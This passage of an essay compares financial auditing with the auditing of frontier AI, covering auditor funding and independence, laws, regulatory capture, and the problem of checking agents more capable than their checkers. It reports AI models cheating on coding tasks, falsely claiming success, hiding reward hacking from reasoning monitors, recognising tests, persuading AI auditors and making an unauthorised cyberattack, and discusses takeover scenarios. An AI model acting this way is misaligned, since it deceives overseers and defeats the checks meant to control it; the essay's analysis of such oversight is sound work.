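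Auditors have no agreed standard of materiality for AI either. An accountant can start by treating errors above 5% of net income as material, but developers and evaluators haven't agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new audit. For now, an outsider can check what a company did much more reliably than whether its model is safe.

### Who would pay, and who would check the auditors?

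AI evaluators are funded by charitable grants and payments from the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an evaluator who criticises a company may lose future work or access to its next model. The money could instead come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in risky fields. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options but ask for progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat trial supports a central pool, though only in combination with random assignment and repeat measurements.

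Independence is harder to achieve in AI auditing than in financial auditing because there are so few AI developers. Common guidelines in finance treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor paid equally by six frontier developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Charitable funding can also come from people in the industry. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, has received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though none from executives, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

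The plan also calls for a non-profit overseer like the PCAOB. The overseer's standards would need government approval, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no single government or industry could control it. One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be a better check than reading the first auditor's files, which may describe work that nobody did. But finding a model's weaknesses takes skill, so if the second auditor finds more, the first may have been less skilled rather than dishonest.

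### Objections

Critics expect auditing to become a box-ticking exercise, because a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, keep some tests private and require companies to promise not to train on them. Such promises may achieve little, since companies have often declined to make them. A better suggestion is to plant distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a company trained a model on them.

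Others doubt that anyone can measure these risks well enough yet. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related objection, that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules covers how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should state their level of assurance and their assumptions. That would make the limits of an audit clearer, but it wouldn't improve the tests. Financial auditors also rely on uncertain estimates, but a company that expects 2% of its customers not to pay learns within a year or so whether it was right, while an AI developer may not learn that its model can help with an attack until somebody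 carries one out.

Another obstacle is that developers fear auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among several people, much as buyers do when they inspect a company before a takeover. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the tests to the developer, though only on small systems that no customer uses.

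There are also very few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They suggest recruiting academics and letting large accounting firms hire specialists as subcontractors. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, so the plan bars lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit but lets other team members hold them if they disclose it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that even some evaluators without shares have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

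### What outsiders can see at the end of 2026

At the start of the year, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and those with early access rarely got more than a few weeks. British and American government institutes had tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR had also seen an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. They knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

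The companies promised much more in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development, and the company committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should control what they publish, do no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

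Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI chose its assessors well but that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Real employee-like access would be a large improvement, because evaluators could watch a model during training and see how the company responds to warnings. But these arrangements are voluntary, unlike the financial audits that listed companies must undergo.

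### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments made similar to California's law, doesn't require this either. Both laws therefore resemble financial disclosure rules, but without a mandatory audit.

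The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, including after release, unless they can't find qualified evaluators or the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. While qualified evaluators are so scarce, the exception for companies that can't find one could matter a good deal.

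In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The full name given in *Congress moves at tech pace* includes the words "Independent Evaluation". The federal government was already intervening less formally. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria.

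### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law requiring outside checks. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, but only through a defined procedure. Every frontier developer would also have to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single careless company could endanger the public.

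Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. In September Amodei had acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy". Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei wanted to control.

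The charge has some basis. A $1 million audit would take 0.1% of a developer's annual budget if that budget were $1 billion, but 5% if it were $20 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule on internal controls was likewise hardest on small companies. A slower race might also help the leader stay ahead. However, a law that covered only frontier developers would spare most small companies, and Amodei's version would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

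Congress could also reduce the risk of capture by deciding who chooses the testers. Licensing the testers wouldn't be enough, because Gujarat's pollution auditors had to requalify every two years and still reported false readings for the factories that hired them.

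## Checking an agent more capable than the checker

A financial auditor knows less about a company than its managers do, but is probably about as clever as they are. People who check an AI system may not be as clever as the system, which could come to understand its work better than anyone who inspects it. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about that situation from the history of managers, contracts and courts.

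### Are human institutions a precedent?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might gradually lose control of AI. The first arises because machines can learn by trial and error only when someone can measure the results quickly. A machine can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of messages, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI does more of the world's work, companies might increasingly earn profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security.

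In Christiano's second scenario, some AI systems come to seek influence, and they game whatever standard people use to check them. If many of these systems failed at once, people might be unable to recover.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that research on principals and agents doesn't support this fear. An agent can often take something extra, which economists call an agency rent, because the principal can't see everything. Hanson thinks rents probably grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose one manager produces 100 and takes a rent of 10, while another produces 200 and takes 20. The owner gets 90 from the first and 180 from the second. The second manager would have to take more than 110 to leave the owner worse off.

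Hanson adds that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage the family's wealth. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by hiring a smarter manager. Hanson therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study places where institutions punish the worst betrayals, so Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able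 to restrain AI.

A list of deposed children doesn't show how often such betrayals happen. As one reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out, we would need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Richard's command of soldiers probably mattered more than his being cleverer than the twelve-year-old he deposed. But the examples do show that an agent can sometimes replace the principal, a danger the economic models usually leave out.

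In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature, consulted specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. They also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the results, so a finding about one kind of contract may not apply to another. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Townsend's lending model, for example, includes no way to forge the evidence, so even an infinitely clever borrower can only misreport the yield, a protection that Enron's investors did not have.

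Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence and later use it against people. This answers Hanson's point about the size of rents but doesn't explain why AI systems would use their influence against people. Hanson objected that critics can dismiss any theory by listing its assumptions.

Hanson claims that smarter agents are no worse "all else equal", but other things may not be equal for AI. He lists hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate among the things that make agents harder to manage. Greater ability could make actions easier to hide, and copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than rival managers do. But a customer can quickly replace one AI with another, and such competition would limit rents. The economic research gives good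 reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes an agent harmful, but little reason to expect today's checks to keep working against an agent that can act in ways the checker hasn't imagined.

### When checking is easier than doing

Many plans for supervising capable AI assume that checking work is easier than doing it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used this argument to propose that AI systems do much of that research while people evaluate the results. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

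Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A machine-checked proof is also easy to verify, because a small program tests every step against fixed rules of logic. A mathematician can accept the proof without following it or trusting whoever wrote it, and has to check only that the theorem, as written for the computer, is the intended one. A bank balance is easy to check for a different reason: the bank has its own record of it.

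Enron's ten-year gas contracts were hard to check because judging a forecast of their value took much the same knowledge as making one. Non-experts can check some other work in part. A customer who can't program will notice that an app is slow, but probably not that it stores passwords insecurely. Another programmer could find that flaw, but the customer would have to know to ask a programmer and be able to recognise a good one.

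*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why research is especially hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish whether the next is safe. Some of the tasks are "crisp", so experts reliably agree on whether the work is right, as with a proof. Others are "fuzzy", and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these. One fuzzy task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty reveals about how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to try.

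Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could mislead people even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Training rewards an AI for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an AI makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 50 in total. If training eliminates exactly those, the AI's next batch of work contains 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones, and reviewers catch about 9. The drop of more than 80% in mistakes caught looks like a great improvement, but reviewers still miss about 41, compared with 50 before.

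AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI system testing whether a model is scheming could name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Future systems might use arguments that no human can follow.

Combining the results is another fuzzy task. If each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and would all miss the flaw if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of missing the flaw is at least 5%, however many more such studies the AI adds. Repeated letters from Wirecard's trustee had the same weakness, because they all came from one source.

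Some of the evidence for these worries comes from current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the claim that later errors will be much harder to find is a prediction, though a plausible one. Undetected errors matter more here than in most research, because people who wrongly judge a powerful AI to be safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake, as physicists did when experiments led them to abandon the aether, a substance they had thought carried light.

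Researchers can at least measure how much reviewers miss. One proposal is to have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team searches for them. Another is to use finished research whose answer the researchers know but which is too recent for the AI to have seen. Such tests resemble the backchecks in Gujarat, although errors planted on purpose may differ from those an AI makes by itself.

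### Simulated auditors and a simulated Enron

A person who can't judge an AI's work could ask a second AI to audit it. Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, tested whether the first AI could talk the second out of its objections.

His 150 cases involved purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and "model cards", which describe an AI model's performance and limits. In every case the AI under audit, the "actor", had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions the actor could then reply, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

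In one case, a model passed its overall test but served some small businesses poorly. The policy treated this as important unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. The auditor objected, and the actor admitted the evidence was incomplete but suggested certifying the model anyway, with a disclosure and more testing later.

When the actor could reply, the auditor went from objecting to approving in about 12% of cases, although the actor supplied no new evidence. There were no false approvals in the 25 cases without a reply. If the true rate there had also been 12%, Krishnan would have had only about a 4% chance (0.88²⁵) of seeing none, so the replies probably swayed the auditor. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation as evidence reduced the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures all involved model cards, and most occurred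 when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so answer its exact objection.

EY gave Wirecard a similar opportunity in 2016, when it asked the company to explain the trustee's denial. Krishnan suggests that an auditor who finds a requirement unsupported should approve only after receiving evidence for it, or after dropping the requirement and explaining why. Under this rule, EY could not have accepted Wirecard's distinction between "direct cash" and "trustee cash" as an answer. But the trustee's second message might have counted as new evidence, so EY would still have had to judge its source.

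Every case in the experiment lacked sufficient evidence, so an auditor that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show whether the reminder also made auditors reject good explanations. An actor trained against this auditor might also have been much more persuasive.

Krishnan has also built a simulation of Enron, which he describes in *Can we build a management flight simulator?* It combines the company's emails, which became public through litigation, with financial data and news. According to his project Strange Lab, a user chooses a date, sees only what people knew by then and tries a different decision.

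One test starts on 30 October 2001, when the Enron executive Sherron Watkins wrote a note about the accounting concerns she had raised with the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August. The simulation ranked four responses. Taking the warning to the board's audit committee, with a copy to Enron's auditor, Andersen, ranked best for risk and trust, though it was slower. Keeping the matter private ranked worst. The other two responses, giving a limited internal warning and leaving the matter with a few lawyers until outside counsel arrived, ranked in between.

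Krishnan calls the simulation's larger forecasts "advisory at best" and says the ranking matches common sense. Matching common sense is weak support for the ranking, because nobody can observe what the other choices would have led to. The simulation also uses language models for some of the characters, and their training data probably includes accounts of how Enron ended. The recommended choice has an obvious problem too, since Andersen's staff were shredding Enron documents that week. Krishnan's experiment with AI auditors is more informative, because he knew the right verdict in every case.

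### Grading an agent's own records

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a less capable checker can read it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in their 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini reward hacking in coding tasks by reading its reasoning. Monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions.

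Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning stays candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

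If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. A supervisor who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the affected run. The affected run was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

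Financial records, like a model's written reasoning, become less reliable once their author gains by changing them. WorldCom's staff, for example, chose false entries that kept a closely watched cost ratio steady. They meant to deceive people, but nothing in Google's figures shows that the model did. Training could have led the model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning simply by rewarding the omission. The practical problem for a supervisor is similar in both cases. Google discovered the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions.

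A model's written reasoning may still be very useful when nobody grades it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team has helped move the field away from the view that such reasoning is often unfaithful. But keeping it away from grading seems hard in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

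### What each check depends on

Financial oversight also uses outside evidence, random tests, penalties and informants. A more capable agent would weaken them in different ways.

| Check | What the checker must be able to do | What the agent must be unable to do | Must the agent have something to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Choose an honest source that knows the answer | Forge the reply or corrupt the source | No |
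| Random tests | Recognise a bad result | Predict the tests or notice when one is happening | Only if the tests are to deter it |
| Penalties | Detect enough violations | Hide most of them | Yes |
| Informants | Tell a credible report from a false one | Silence or fool everyone who knows | No, but the informant may |

The checker needs the least skill to use outside evidence. A junior auditor can read a letter from a bank's head office as well as an expert can. But the value of outside evidence depends heavily on whether the agent can forge it. A cloud provider's records of what an AI did are better than the AI's own only if the AI can't break into the provider's computers. This is a realistic concern because, according to Baum's *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026), the Hugging Face incident involved an unauthorised cyberattack by an AI model.

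Intelligence doesn't help anyone predict a fair random draw. Testers can also put a model through the same situation thousands of times. But the model may recognise the test. Baum warns that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in safety training.

Penalties work only if violations can be detected and the violator has something to lose. The reasoning of the inspection game also applies to a model in training, except that training can lower the chance of detection by making the model better at hiding violations. Baum therefore argues that more training can make a model less safe, and that better monitors lead to a contest in which even one loss might be disastrous for people.

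Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to the chance of detection much as managers do. In a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model's beliefs about oversight affected whether it gamed a task. It is much less clear what a system stands to lose once training is over. A court can still punish its developer, which has money and a reputation to lose, but only after somebody discovers the violation.

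If AI systems take over the jobs in which employees have noticed fraud, fewer people will be in a position to report it. Other AI systems could report misconduct instead, though a system with the same training as the one it watches might miss the same problems or accept the same excuses. An AI informant would have the advantage of no career to protect, unlike Diana Henze and the other employees who reported fraud.
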